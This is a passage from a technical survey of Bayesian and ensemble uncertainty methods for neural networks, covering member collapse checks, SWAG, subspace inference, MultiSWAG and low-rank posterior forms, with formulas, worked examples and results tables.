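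Choi and colleagues trained 32 members with five ranks from 1 to 16 and six initial scales from 0.1 to 3. At a scale of 0.1, the members disagreed on at most about 1% of test examples at every rank. At larger scales, disagreement reached 5–6% on Adult and 14–17% on Higgs, a set of simulated particle collisions. Rank mattered only once the scale was large enough. At a scale of 1, raising the rank from 1 to 16 increased the average KL divergence between members from 0.006 to 0.022 on Adult and from 0.006 to 0.063 on Higgs. This is the clearest demonstration that initialization can determine whether members end up different, although it comes from networks trained on tabular data.

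Accuracy generally improved as the members moved away from near-identity, but the most diverse settings were not always the best. Calibration sometimes worsened as accuracy improved. On a forest cover data set, the most accurate setting improved accuracy by 2.6% over TabM but worsened ECE. That setting had rank 1, so extra rank cannot explain the gain. These comparisons also favour LoMETab somewhat, because they compare its best setting for each data set with a fixed TabM.

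Higher rank also uses more memory. For a 512 × 512 layer with 16 members of rank 16, the matrices Aₖ and Bₖ hold 16 × 16 × 1,024 = 262,144 numbers, as many as W itself. Choi and colleagues leave open whether the added diversity improves OOD detection.

### How to check for collapse

Accuracy and NLL can look normal even when all the members are the same network, so detecting this requires comparing the members with each other. The following procedure works for BatchEnsemble and, with one addition, for rank-1 BNNs.

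1. Collect three sets of inputs: ordinary test data, corrupted or shifted data, and data unlike anything in training.
2. Save each member's probabilities separately. For a rank-1 BNN, first set every factor to its centre, so that noise doesn't hide a collapse.
3. Compute the fraction of inputs on which two members choose different classes, and average it over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Two members that are both 94% accurate can disagree on at most 12% of the ordinary test data, so divide by the error rate before comparing models of different accuracy.
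4. Compute the divergence, H(average prediction) − average of H(member's prediction), and average it over the inputs. It lies between 0 and log K, which is 1.39 for four members.
5. Build each member's matrices Wₖ, join them into one long vector per member and compute the cosine similarity of each pair. Comparing r and s directly can mislead, because doubling one and halving the other changes nothing.
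6. Train a few separate networks of the same design and repeat the measurements on them.

Divergence measures differences between the members' predicted probabilities even when they choose the same class. For example, two members that give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) have zero disagreement but a divergence of 0.032. For regression, the variance of the members' predicted means measures how much they differ.

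No fixed threshold suits every task, so the divergence has to be judged against that of separate networks. A divergence of 0.002 is hard to interpret by itself, but in the experiments of Zamyatin and colleagues it was a twentieth of what separate networks produced. If training even two more networks takes too much compute, one can compare the average NLL of the individual members with the NLL of their averaged prediction. The NLL of the averaged prediction is never higher, and a gap near zero means that averaging barely helps.

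Weight similarity needs the most careful interpretation. A value near 1 on every layer, together with almost no disagreement between members, is strong evidence of collapse. A low value does not rule out collapse, because different weights can compute the same function. In a ReLU network, for instance, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Recording the similarity at the start of training as well shows whether the members converged during training or were similar from the start.

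A rank-1 BNN also requires restoring the noise and measuring the divergence twice, once among draws from one component and once among draws from different components. If the two values are about equal, the components have merged and all the remaining diversity comes from the spread within each component.

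## SWAG and subspace inference: a posterior from the training path

A rank-1 BNN normally learns its noise during training, so practitioners must choose this method before training starts. SWAG and subspace inference instead start with a network that already performs well. Both keep the optimiser moving among good weight settings for a while and build a distribution from the settings it visits.

### How SWAG fits a Gaussian

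*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced SWAG, whose name combines stochastic weight averaging (SWA) with "Gaussian". SWAG holds the learning rate high and constant, so the weights keep moving around a region of low loss instead of settling as they do when ordinary training lowers the rate.

1. Start from trained weights and run stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a high constant learning rate.
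2. After each epoch, take a snapshot of all the weights.
3. Update two running averages, one of the snapshots and one of their squares, entry by entry.
4. Subtract the running average from the snapshot and store the difference as a column of a matrix D, keeping only the last L columns.
5. At the end, let w̄ be the average of the snapshots and compute the variance of each weight, v = (average of the squares) − w̄².

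The posterior is a Gaussian with mean w̄ and covariance

Σ = ½ [diag(v) + DDᵀ/(L − 1)]

To draw a network from it, one computes

w = w̄ + √(v/2) ∘ z₁ + Dz₂/√(2(L − 1))

where z₁ holds one standard Gaussian number per weight and z₂ holds L of them. Maddox and colleagues halve the sum because both parts of it contain the variance of each weight. The covariances between weights appear only in the second part, so halving shrinks them too, and SWAG's correlations tend to be about half as strong as those in the snapshots.

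Take two weights whose sum the data fix at 4, and suppose the three snapshots are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), counting the starting weights as the first. Their average is w̄ = (2, 2), and the average of the squares is 4.667 for both weights, so v = (0.667, 0.667). The running average is (1.5, 2.5) after the second snapshot and (2, 2) after the third, which makes the columns of D (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1). With L = 2, the covariance is

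| Σ | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight 1** | 0.958 | −0.625 |
| **Weight 2** | −0.625 | 0.958 |

The correlation between the two weights is −0.65, weaker than the −1 in the snapshots, but a mean-field posterior could not represent any correlation. Drawing z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (0, 1) gives the weights (3.28, 1.29), which add up to 4.58 instead of 4 because the noise from z₁ does not preserve the sum.

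### Storage and batch normalisation

SWAG stores L + 2 vectors, each as long as the network's full list of weights. Maddox and colleagues use L = 20, which gives 22 vectors. The 512 × 512 layer then requires 5,767,168 numbers, compared with 270,336 for a rank-1 BNN with four components. The vectors can stay outside GPU memory until they are needed, but they take up as much space as 22 separately trained networks, so SWAG saves training time rather than memory.

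Each draw also creates a complete new network, which all the examples in a batch share. With batch normalisation, Maddox and colleagues therefore recompute the running averages by passing training data through every sampled network, and they found that skipping this step made the NLL significantly worse. On ImageNet they use a random 10% of the training images for each draw, so 30 draws take as many forward passes as three epochs. The sampled networks can be reused without repeating this step, but that requires storing them, or at least their random seeds and normalisation statistics. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, avoided the recomputation by training their image classifiers with normalisation that doesn't depend on the other examples in a batch.

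### Why the path might resemble a posterior

Consider one weight w with loss hw²/2, where h is the curvature. SGD with learning rate η sees the gradient hw plus noise of variance c. After many steps the variance of w settles at

Var(w) = ηc / (h(2 − ηh)) ≈ ηc/(2h)

The approximation holds for small η. A Gaussian posterior also has variance proportional to 1/h, so the snapshots spread out most where the posterior is widest. Maddox and colleagues illustrate this with the function (x + y)² + 0.05(x − y)², which curves 20 times as strongly in one direction as in the other. With equal noise in every direction, the SGD iterates settled into a Gaussian of the right shape.

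In this formula, the variance grows with the learning rate, so the width of the posterior depends on an optimiser setting. The shape is also wrong if the noise c differs between directions. Earlier theory by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei gives a learning rate at which the spread best matches the posterior, but Maddox and colleagues found that this meant rates of at least 1 to 3, when 0.1 or 0.01 is normal. The theory also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, but at the end of training, the curvature of the loss for a 164-layer image classifier ranged from −272 to 3,580.

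The case for SWAG is therefore mainly empirical. Maddox and colleagues measured the loss of that classifier along the main directions of SWAG's covariance and found that it rose more slowly in directions with more variance. They expect SWAG to underestimate the variance along random directions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to all the stored columns of D.

They also cite evidence that SGD moves mostly in directions where the loss curves strongly, which seems to contradict the calculation above. Both can be true if the gradient noise is tiny in the flattest directions. SGD then hardly moves in those directions, although the posterior is widest there. Among the remaining directions, SGD still spreads furthest where the curvature is lower. Missing the flattest directions may do little harm to predictions if moving along them doesn't change the network's outputs.

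### What SWAG achieved

On CIFAR, Maddox and colleagues trained each network for 300 epochs and took snapshots after epoch 160. On ImageNet, they started from published weights and trained for ten more epochs, taking four snapshots per epoch. They averaged all predictions over 30 draws. They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on STL-10, which has nearly the same classes but photographs from a different source. The table gives the NLL for Wide ResNet-28-10, except on ImageNet, where the network is ResNet-152. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant fitted on held-out data.

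| Test data | Ordinary network | w̄ alone | SWAG without D | SWAG | w̄ with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.796 | 0.668 | 0.615 | 0.608 | 0.613 |
| ImageNet | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.858 | 0.821 | 0.823 |
| STL-10 | 1.131 | 1.005 | 0.934 | 0.871 | 0.971 |

Much of SWAG's advantage can come from its centre, w̄. Moving from the ordinary weights to w̄ gives 68% of the total improvement on CIFAR-100 but only 7% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the spread around w̄ makes the NLL slightly worse. The spread improves calibration more than accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 82.4% with w̄ and 82.2% with SWAG, while the ECE fell from 0.068 to 0.011. Temperature scaling did about as well on data like the training data, but not on STL-10, where a temperature fitted to the original images did not suit the new ones.

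SWAG was only slightly better than an ordinary network at separating unfamiliar classes from familiar ones. Maddox and colleagues trained a network on five classes of CIFAR-10 and compared the entropy of its predictions on those classes with the entropy on the other five. The two distributions of entropy were further apart with SWAG (a symmetrized KL divergence of 3.31) than with an ordinary network (3.14), but they were closest with SWAG without D (2.27).

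The comparison with deep ensembles is hard to settle because two papers by overlapping groups report different results for SWAG. For the 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues report an NLL of 0.660 for SWAG, 0.692 for an ensemble of three networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) lists 0.708 for SWAG with the same network and data, which is worse than the ensemble of three. That ensemble was also more accurate than SWAG, at 82.1% against 79.9%.

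SWAG can fail outright when data are scarce. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) ran it on 50 random training sets of each size for five regression problems. With 30 examples, 58% to 88% of runs succeeded, depending on the problem, while with 200 examples at least 94% did. The paper's main SWAG results exclude failed runs, which makes the method look more reliable on small training sets than it is.

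Recent applications of SWAG are fairly specialised. *Bayesian Pseudo Posterior Mechanism for Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) uses it for privacy-preserving training. *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) uses it to generate artificial tables and describes SWAG's practical applications as niche. The printed covariance formula varies between papers, which matters when comparing implementations. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025), which models the forces between atoms, halves only the diagonal part. In the two-weight example, this would change the correlation from −0.65 to −0.79 and raise both variances by 65%.

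### A posterior in a handful of dimensions

SWAG has to assume a Gaussian because its posterior covers millions of weights. Izmailov and colleagues instead shrink the space until more accurate methods become practical. They write

w = ŵ + Pz

where ŵ is a good setting of the weights, P has a few fixed columns, and only the short vector z is random. Li and colleagues used the same formula to measure intrinsic dimension, but they started from random weights and needed hundreds of dimensions. Here ŵ is usually the average w̄ from SWA, so z only has to describe variation around a network that already works.

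The posterior over z follows from Bayes' theorem, with the likelihood p(D | ŵ + Pz). It gives no probability to weights outside the subspace, so Izmailov and colleagues describe the result as a different model, not a reparameterization of the original.

They choose the columns of P in three ways:

- **Random subspace.** Each column is a random vector of length 1, which costs almost nothing to generate.
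- **Principal-component subspace.** The columns are the directions in which the last 20 SGD snapshots vary most. For a network with 36 million weights, finding them took four minutes on a laptop, while training the network had taken about eight hours on a graphics card.
- **Curve subspace.** One trains two networks separately and then finds a curve of low loss that joins them. The plane through the two endpoints and the middle of the curve is the subspace. This takes about three times as much computation as training one network.

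In the two-weight example, the snapshots differ from their average by (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1), so the only principal component is the direction (1, −1). Every w = (2, 2) + z(1, −1) satisfies the constraint exactly, unlike the SWAG draw above. But this also fixes the sum of the weights at 4, even if the data don't determine it exactly.

### Sampling or fitting z

Elliptical slice sampling draws from the posterior over z and has no step size to tune. It requires a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Given a current point z, one update works as follows.

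1. Draw a second point ν from the prior.
2. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and set the threshold log p(D | z) + log u.
3. Pick a random angle θ and propose z′ = z cos θ + ν sin θ.
4. If log p(D | z′) is above the threshold, move to z′. If not, narrow the range of angles towards zero and return to step 3.

At θ = 0 the proposal is z, which always passes, so the search ends. Mixing two independent draws from the prior in this way gives another draw from the prior, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The threshold accounts for the likelihood. Each attempt requires a forward pass over the whole training set but no gradients.

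The alternative is to fit a mean-field Gaussian to z with the variational loss, which can be computed on small batches. The fit stores only ten numbers for five dimensions. It suits the random and principal-component subspaces, where the posterior is roughly Gaussian. In the curve subspace, the region of good weights is curved. On a small regression problem, slice sampling captured that shape, but neither a mean-field Gaussian nor a far more flexible variational family fit it reasonably well.

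### Why so small a space needs tempering

With 50,000 training images and only five unknowns, the ordinary posterior is extremely narrow. In a quadratic approximation with a flat prior, each random direction adds half a unit to the total training loss of a typical draw. The five directions together add 2.5, or 0.00005 per image. The sampled networks fit the data almost equally well and lie close together, so they make nearly the same predictions, and averaging them changes little.

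Izmailov and colleagues widen the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power:

p_T(z | D) ∝ p(D | z)^(1/T) p(z)

The temperature T divides the log-likelihood, so T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and as T grows the posterior approaches the prior. "Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning" uses T = 5,000 for the random and principal-component subspaces, so the 50,000 training images count as ten. It uses T = 10,000 for the curve subspace, so they count as five. If the summed loss has a curvature of 50,000 along one direction and the prior's standard deviation is 1, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.0045 at T = 1 and 0.30 at T = 5,000.

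This is the same as multiplying the KL term in a variational loss by β = T. It widens the posterior, whereas the β values below 1 mentioned earlier narrow it.

Subspace inference didn't improve on ordinary training near T = 1, but it worked well at temperatures between about 1,000 and 10,000. Izmailov and colleagues chose T by cross-validation, so Bayes' theorem determined mainly the shape of the posterior, while its width was set by held-out predictions. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) defend tempering in general, arguing that every realistic model is misspecified, so it would be surprising if T = 1 were the best choice. That is a fair reason to consider other values, but it doesn't explain why T should be as high as 5,000, and much of their discussion concerns temperatures below 1. A more direct reason for a high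 temperature is that freezing millions of weights removes most of the uncertainty, and raising T restores some of it along the remaining directions.

### Results in the three subspaces

The choice of directions matters most away from the data. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a small network to 400 points in three separate intervals of a single input. Predictive uncertainty hardly grew outside the intervals when they used a ten-dimensional random subspace. It did grow with ten principal components, and it adapted best in the two-dimensional curve subspace. A small subspace can therefore contain many networks that fit the data well but make similar predictions away from it, where their predictions should differ. The measurements of intrinsic dimension had not ruled this out.

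On CIFAR-100, with the 164-layer network, the differences were smaller.

| Subspace | NLL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (w̄ alone) | 0.737 | 80.2% |
| Random | 0.686 | 80.2% |
| Principal components | 0.665 | 80.5% |
| Curve | 0.649 | 81.6% |

The curve result uses two trained networks, so the comparison isn't at equal compute. The gap between the random and principal-component subspaces is also uncertain. The paper's appendix lists an NLL of 0.686 for slice sampling with principal components, with the same value and standard deviation as for the random subspace. One of the entries is probably a copying error, and if the appendix is right, the gap disappears. The paper also gives the dimension of these subspaces as five in one place and ten in another.

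Subspace inference was more accurate than SWAG's, but this made little difference to image classification. On CIFAR-100 with Wide ResNet-28-10, variational inference over principal components reached an NLL of 0.605, compared with 0.608 for SWAG. With the older VGG-16, SWAG did better, at 0.948 compared with 0.990. Izmailov and colleagues found that SWAG overestimated the variance along the first principal component, an error that inference within the subspace corrects.

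The regression results were more favourable. On the Elevators data set, 95% prediction intervals contained the true value 85.7% of the time for an ordinary network, 89.2% for SWAG and 94.4% for slice sampling over principal components. Slice sampling was unreliable on the Pol data set, where its log-likelihood averaged −0.19 with a standard deviation of 2.8 across data splits. SWAG averaged 1.53.

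Researchers have since looked for better directions than those of the SGD path. In *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, Faller and Martin (2025) start from the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights whose covariance comes from the curvature of the loss. They derive a subspace that is optimal for this approximation in a certain sense, and find that the reduced posterior closely matches the full one. A version that needs less computation generally did better than earlier subspace methods. This supports the idea that a few directions can suffice, but only for reproducing a Gaussian around one solution. *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes active subspaces, whose directions are the main singular vectors of a set of sampled gradients. They don't require a training path, and they tend to contain directions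 in which small changes have large effects.

### Shared directions and scale directions

A column of P or D changes every weight in the network in fixed proportions, while a rank-1 factor changes only one row or column of one layer. Wide ResNet-28-10 has roughly 20,000 rank-1 factors, one for each input and output channel of every layer.

| | Rank-1 BNN, four components | SWAG, L = 20 | Subspace, five dimensions |
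|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | About 20,000 per component | 20, plus noise on every weight | 5 |
| Stored numbers | 36.6 million | 803 million | 219 million |
| Source of the directions | The rows and columns of each layer | Snapshots after training | Snapshots after training |
| Source of the spread | Variational loss | Learning rate | Posterior over z and T |

SWAG and subspace inference can correlate any two weights positively or negatively, even across layers. For example, a single column of D can represent a larger weight in the third layer compensating for a smaller one in the tenth. Independent rank-1 factors cannot represent this relationship within a component, because the noise is sampled separately for each layer. Layers in a rank-1 BNN vary together only when the prediction switches from one component to another. Unlike independent factors, SWAG can also negatively correlate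 two positive weights in the same row of a layer's weight matrix, as in the two-weight example.

Rank-1 factors work better when there are many separate sources of uncertainty. Suppose the data leave the scales of 1,000 units independently uncertain. Rank-1 factors can give each unit its own spread. The 20 columns of D can change these scales only in 20 fixed combinations, and the independent noise that SWAG adds to single weights largely cancels in a wide layer instead of rescaling a unit. The count of 20,000 overstates the freedom of rank-1 factors, though, because the output factor of one layer and the input factor of the next often rescale the same unit. In a ReLU network with positive factors and no bias or normalisation between the layers, only the product of the two factors matters.

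Rank-1 factors are also cheaper to sample. Giving every example its own z in a five-dimensional subspace takes six matrix products per layer, one for ŵ and one for each column of P, because

(Ŵ + Σⱼ zⱼPⱼ)x = Ŵx + Σⱼ zⱼ(Pⱼx)

where Ŵ and Pⱼ are the parts of ŵ and of column j that belong to the layer. The rank-1 identity takes one. Both path-based methods become much lighter if the network they describe is small. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) fits SWAG to a small set of fine-tuning parameters, and *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) carries subspace inference over to the adapters of language models.

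### MultiSWAG and the case for several modes

A SWAG posterior surrounds a single solution. Wilson and Izmailov argue that this is a poor use of samples, because the aim is to compute the posterior predictive and two networks that make the same predictions contribute hardly more than one. Training again from a new random start usually leads to a different region of good weights, or mode, where the predictions differ more than they do within one region. Each new region takes another full training run, however, while further draws from a region already found take no training. Their method, MultiSWAG, therefore fits a SWAG posterior to each of K separately trained networks and averages draws from all of them:

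q(w) = (1/K) Σₖ N(w; w̄ₖ, Σₖ)

Evidence for the first half of the argument comes from a regression problem small enough for 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to give a nearly exact predictive distribution. As networks were added to a deep ensemble, its predictions quickly approached that distribution. Drawing more samples from a mean-field posterior barely helped, and its predictions remained far too confident between clusters of data.

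Wilson and Izmailov tested a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. MultiSWAG, with 20 draws from each posterior, typically had a lower NLL than a deep ensemble with the same number of training runs. The difference was largest with few runs or heavy corruption. With ten runs, however, MultiSWAG averages predictions from 200 forward passes, compared with ten for the ensemble. They therefore tried MultiSWA, which averages the predictions of the K centres w̄ₖ and needs no more passes than an ensemble. It also beat the deep ensemble, so part of MultiSWAG's gain comes from better centres.

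They also trained ResNet-18 at different widths on CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels shuffled. The error of ordinary networks fell, rose and fell again as width increased, a pattern known as double descent. SWAG reduced the rise, and MultiSWAG removed it.

Jordahn and colleagues tested the same idea with larger ensembles and found a limit to it. They trained 30 networks for each of five combinations of network and data, covering images, the sentiment of sentences and the properties of molecules. They then fitted SWAG and two methods that put a distribution on the last layer only, and combined up to 20 of the results. These are the NLLs for a 16-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100:

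| Networks combined | Deep ensemble | MultiSWA | MultiSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 1.002 | 0.960 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.863 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.802 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.782 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.772 |

Adding spread around each solution helped with one or two networks and hurt with five or more. With 20 networks, the ECE was 0.049 for the deep ensemble and 0.079 for MultiSWAG. Most of the other datasets showed a similar pattern, but MultiSWAG kept a small lead over the deep ensemble on the molecules. With large ensembles, MultiSWAG still tended to be slightly better at OOD detection, but its predictions on familiar data were worse. Too few draws cannot explain the result, because performance had levelled off by the 200 draws used.

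They also had to tune SWAG's learning rate carefully. For most networks they tried 21 rates for 100 epochs each, which is as long as the 16-layer network's original training. On the sentiment data, the extra training made SWAG's centre worse, raising the NLL of a single network from 0.412 to 0.486, probably because the network was already overfitting.

These findings are compatible with those of Wilson and Izmailov, whose largest gains came with few networks or badly corrupted images. Jordahn and colleagues did not test corrupted images. The findings also suggest that the width of each posterior should depend on how many posteriors are in the ensemble. Jordahn and colleagues had tuned each SWAG posterior to predict well on its own. Averaging several such posteriors adds their disagreement to the spread each already has, which can make the average underconfident. Multiplying all the covariances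 by a common factor below 1 improved the NLL in nearly every case they tried. For ensembles of five and ten on CIFAR-10, a well-chosen factor worked better than keeping the full spread or removing it entirely.

Rank-1 BNNs may have the same problem. Their usual loss averages the components' log-likelihoods, so training fits each component's spread as if that component predicted alone. The effect may be small with the usual four components, since local spread mostly did harm in larger ensembles in these experiments. But the components of a rank-1 BNN share nearly all their weights, so extra spread could become harmful at a different number of components.

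## Higher-rank posteriors and low-rank adapters

The obvious way to make rank-1 noise more flexible is to raise its rank, but multiplicative noise then becomes expensive. If the mask is a sum of ρ outer products, the layer computes

W′x = Σₖ rₖ ∘ W(sₖ ∘ x), for k = 1 to ρ

so a mask of rank 2 takes two products with the full matrix W, as many as two separate draws from a rank-1 network. Other methods put the low-rank structure somewhere else. The table lists four places for it, for a layer with m outputs and d inputs.

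| What has rank ρ | Distribution of the weights | Stored numbers | 512 × 512 layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table of standard deviations | wᵢⱼ independent, with standard deviation (UVᵀ)ᵢⱼ | md + ρ(m + d) | 264,192 at ρ = 2 |
| The covariance between weights | Gaussian with covariance DDᵀ/ρ + diag(σ²) | (ρ + 2)md | 1,048,576 at ρ = 2 |
| The weight matrix | W = ABᵀ, with A and B random | 2ρ(m + d) | 30,720 at ρ = 15 |
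| A change to frozen weights | W = W₀ + BA, with A random | md frozen, ρ(m + 2d) trained | 262,144 and 12,288 at ρ = 8 |

A mean-field posterior for the same layer stores 524,288 numbers, and a rank-1 BNN with one component stores 264,192.

### A low-rank table of standard deviations

Any matrix can be written as a sum of outer products of perpendicular unit vectors, each scaled by a singular value. Keeping the ρ terms with the largest singular values gives the closest matrix of rank ρ. In *The k-tied Normal Distribution*, Swiatkowski, Roth and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary mean-field networks and applied this decomposition to each layer's posterior standard deviations, arranged in a matrix the same shape as W. The first term accounted for most of the variation in this matrix, and the first two for nearly all of it. The posterior means did not have this low-rank structure.

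The k-tied normal builds in this pattern. It gives weight wᵢⱼ the standard deviation Σₖ uᵢₖvⱼₖ, where U and V have only a few columns. The weights stay independent, so this is still a mean-field posterior, but it needs less memory. With one column each (ρ = 1), it uses one number per row and one per column of the weight matrix, like rank-1 noise. But here a weight's standard deviation doesn't depend on the weight's size, so a weight near zero can be very uncertain.

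Swiatkowski and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. They replaced the standard deviations of trained networks with low-rank approximations, and they also trained networks with the k-tied form throughout. These are the NLLs:

| Standard deviations | Replaced, MNIST | Replaced, CIFAR-10 | Trained, MNIST | Trained, CIFAR-100 | Trained, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.100 | 0.495 | 0.133 | 2.16 | 0.478 |
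| Rank 1 | 0.677 | 0.658 | 0.155 | 2.12 | 0.512 |
| Rank 2 | 0.107 | 0.503 | 0.129 | 2.15 | 0.484 |
| Rank 3 | 0.106 | 0.501 | 0.120 | 2.13 | 0.491 |

Imposing rank 1 on a trained network greatly reduces performance on both image datasets, and using rank 2 instead restores almost all of it. Rank 1 does much less harm when the restriction applies during training, and on CIFAR-100 it gave the best result. The means can evidently adapt to a simpler pattern of noise during training. The CIFAR-100 network used tied deviations only in its two fully connected layers, so it is a weaker test of the restriction.

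Tying also makes the standard deviations easier to learn, because each entry of U and V receives gradients from a whole row or column. After 1,000 steps on MNIST, the signal-to-noise ratio of these gradients in one layer was about 4 for the unrestricted table and 7,500 at rank 2. After 9,000 steps, the gap in signal-to-noise ratio had almost gone, but the k-tied network's validation loss was 1.8, compared with 15.4 for the unrestricted network. Their final losses were similar, so the benefit was faster training.

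### A low-rank covariance

Tomczak, Swaroop and Turner (2020), in *Efficient Low Rank Gaussian Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, do model correlations. Their covariance has the same form as SWAG's, with a low-rank part plus a diagonal, but it covers one layer at a time and they fit it with the variational loss. Each column of D has an entry for every weight in the layer, which explains the memory use in the table above. (Toure and Stephens list a far smaller count for this method, which is correct only for the k-tied normal.)

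A new form of local reparameterisation makes the method practical. Let Dₖ be column k of D, reshaped into a matrix like W, and let S be the matrix of diagonal variances. The layer's output is

μx + (1/√ρ) Σₖ zₖ Dₖx + √(S x²) ∘ ε

where each zₖ is a single Gaussian number, ε has one Gaussian number per output, and the square and square root apply to each entry. Every example can have its own z and ε, at a cost of ρ + 2 matrix products. When Tomczak and colleagues instead shared one draw across each batch, the NLL on MNIST rose from 0.057 to 0.112. The KL term needs only the determinant of a ρ × ρ matrix, although the full covariance has a row for every weight.

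On a network with ten hidden units, raising the rank improved both the variational loss and the predictions. On a network with two layers of 100 units, adding low-rank terms to a learned diagonal made no difference, and the network underfitted at every rank. Tomczak and colleagues then fixed the diagonal at a small constant, so that nearly all the noise came from the ρ shared directions. The validation NLL fell from 0.076 without low-rank terms to 0.057 with them. Fixing the diagonal gives the posterior less freedom than learning it, and may have worked better on larger networks partly because it reduces the noise.

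With the fixed diagonal, the effect of rank depended on the architecture. AlexNet is an older convolutional network, and STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images.

| Rank | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 NLL | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 ECE | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 NLL | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 NLL | AlexNet, STL-10 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.413 | 0.044 | 1.819 | 0.723 | 1.088 |
| 2 | 0.395 | 0.033 | 1.747 | 0.687 | 1.145 |
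| 3 | 0.386 | 0.025 | 1.695 | 0.681 | 1.138 |
| 4 | 0.382 | 0.018 | 1.634 | 0.678 | 1.181 |

ResNet-18 was still improving at rank 4 on both CIFAR datasets, mostly in calibration. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy rose only from 87.0% to 87.2%. The ordinary ResNet-18 in this comparison reached 87.7%, well below the 93.8% that Zamyatin and colleagues' BatchEnsemble reached with the same architecture, so it is unclear how much a higher rank would help a better-trained network.

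Tomczak and colleagues also explain why the right rank cannot be determined from theory alone. Suppose the true posterior is Gaussian and the approximation has ρ free directions plus one common variance for all the others. The best approximation matches the ρ widest directions exactly and gives the rest the harmonic mean of their variances. If the true variances are 4, 1, 1 and 1, rank 1 is exact. If they are 4, 3, 2 and 1, rank 1 gives the last three directions a common variance of 1.64, which is wrong for all of them. The right rank depends on how the variances are spread, which nobody knows in advance for a real network.

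### A random matrix of low rank

Toure and Stephens replace the full weight matrix with a product, W = ABᵀ, where A has a row for each output, B has a row for each input and both have ρ columns. Every entry of A and B has an independent Gaussian posterior. The layer computes A(Bᵀx) without building W. For the 512 × 512 layer, this takes less memory than a point estimate of the full matrix when ρ is below 128.

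In a rank-1 BNN, the noise only rescales the weight matrix, which usually still has full rank. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, every weight matrix drawn from the posterior has rank at most ρ. The set of such matrices has zero volume in the space of all matrices, like a surface in a room. The posterior therefore has no density in that space, which is why the title calls it "singular". This doesn't affect training or sampling in practice, because they use only the densities of A and B.

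**Correlations.** Although the entries of A and B are independent, the weights built from them are not. Writing bars for means, the covariance of two weights in the same row i is

Cov(wᵢⱼ, wᵢₗ) = Σₖ Var(aᵢₖ) b̄ⱼₖ b̄ₗₖ

A similar formula holds for two weights in the same column. Two weights in different rows and different columns have zero covariance, as with independent rank-1 factors, so a higher rank does not correlate more pairs of weights, but it allows correlations of either sign. For example, suppose ρ = 2, the first row of A is (a₁, a₂) with means (1, 1) and standard deviations of 0.1, and the first two rows of B are fixed at (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The first two weights in the top row of W are then 2a₁ − a₂ and 2a₂ − a₁. Both have mean 1, and their correlation is −0.8. Each has a standard deviation of 0.22, but their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Independent rank-1 factors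 cannot produce a negative correlation between two weights with positive means in the same row.

**The error bound.** Restricting the rank also restricts what the network can compute. Let W* be the best full-rank matrix and W*_ρ its closest approximation of rank ρ. Suppose that moving the output by one unit changes the loss by at most c, and that no input is longer than R. The expected losses of the two matrices then differ by at most

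c R √(σ²_{ρ+1} + σ²_{ρ+2} + …)

where the σ's are the discarded singular values of W*. If the singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 0.5, keeping two of them gives cR√1.25, or about 1.12cR. A trained ABᵀ may not reach W*_ρ, and a second term in the bound covers this distance. The theorem concerns a single linear map, so it doesn't bound the error of a deep network, where later layers can amplify an early mistake.

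Toure and Stephens choose the rank ρ by trying several values in short training runs with few Monte Carlo samples. If a trained ordinary network is available, the singular values of its matrices can narrow the search, since a low rank is enough for a matrix whose singular values fall quickly. They used rank 15 for hospital records, 16 for a small transformer, and 14 and 20 for the two layers of a recurrent network. A low rank saves little on a narrow matrix. One matrix in the recurrent network's first layer is 15 × 256, and at rank 14 its posterior has 7,588 parameters, compared with 7,680 for mean-field.

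Initializing A and B from the decomposition of a trained matrix gave no consistent benefit. The low-rank transformer had 1.5 million parameters, against 19.8 million for its mean-field counterpart, but peak memory only halved. Full training took 8.2 minutes for the low-rank model and 23.1 minutes for the mean-field one. In a benchmark with matched conditions, however, an epoch took 5.9 and 6.5 seconds respectively, so most of the difference in training time must have come from something other than the time per step.

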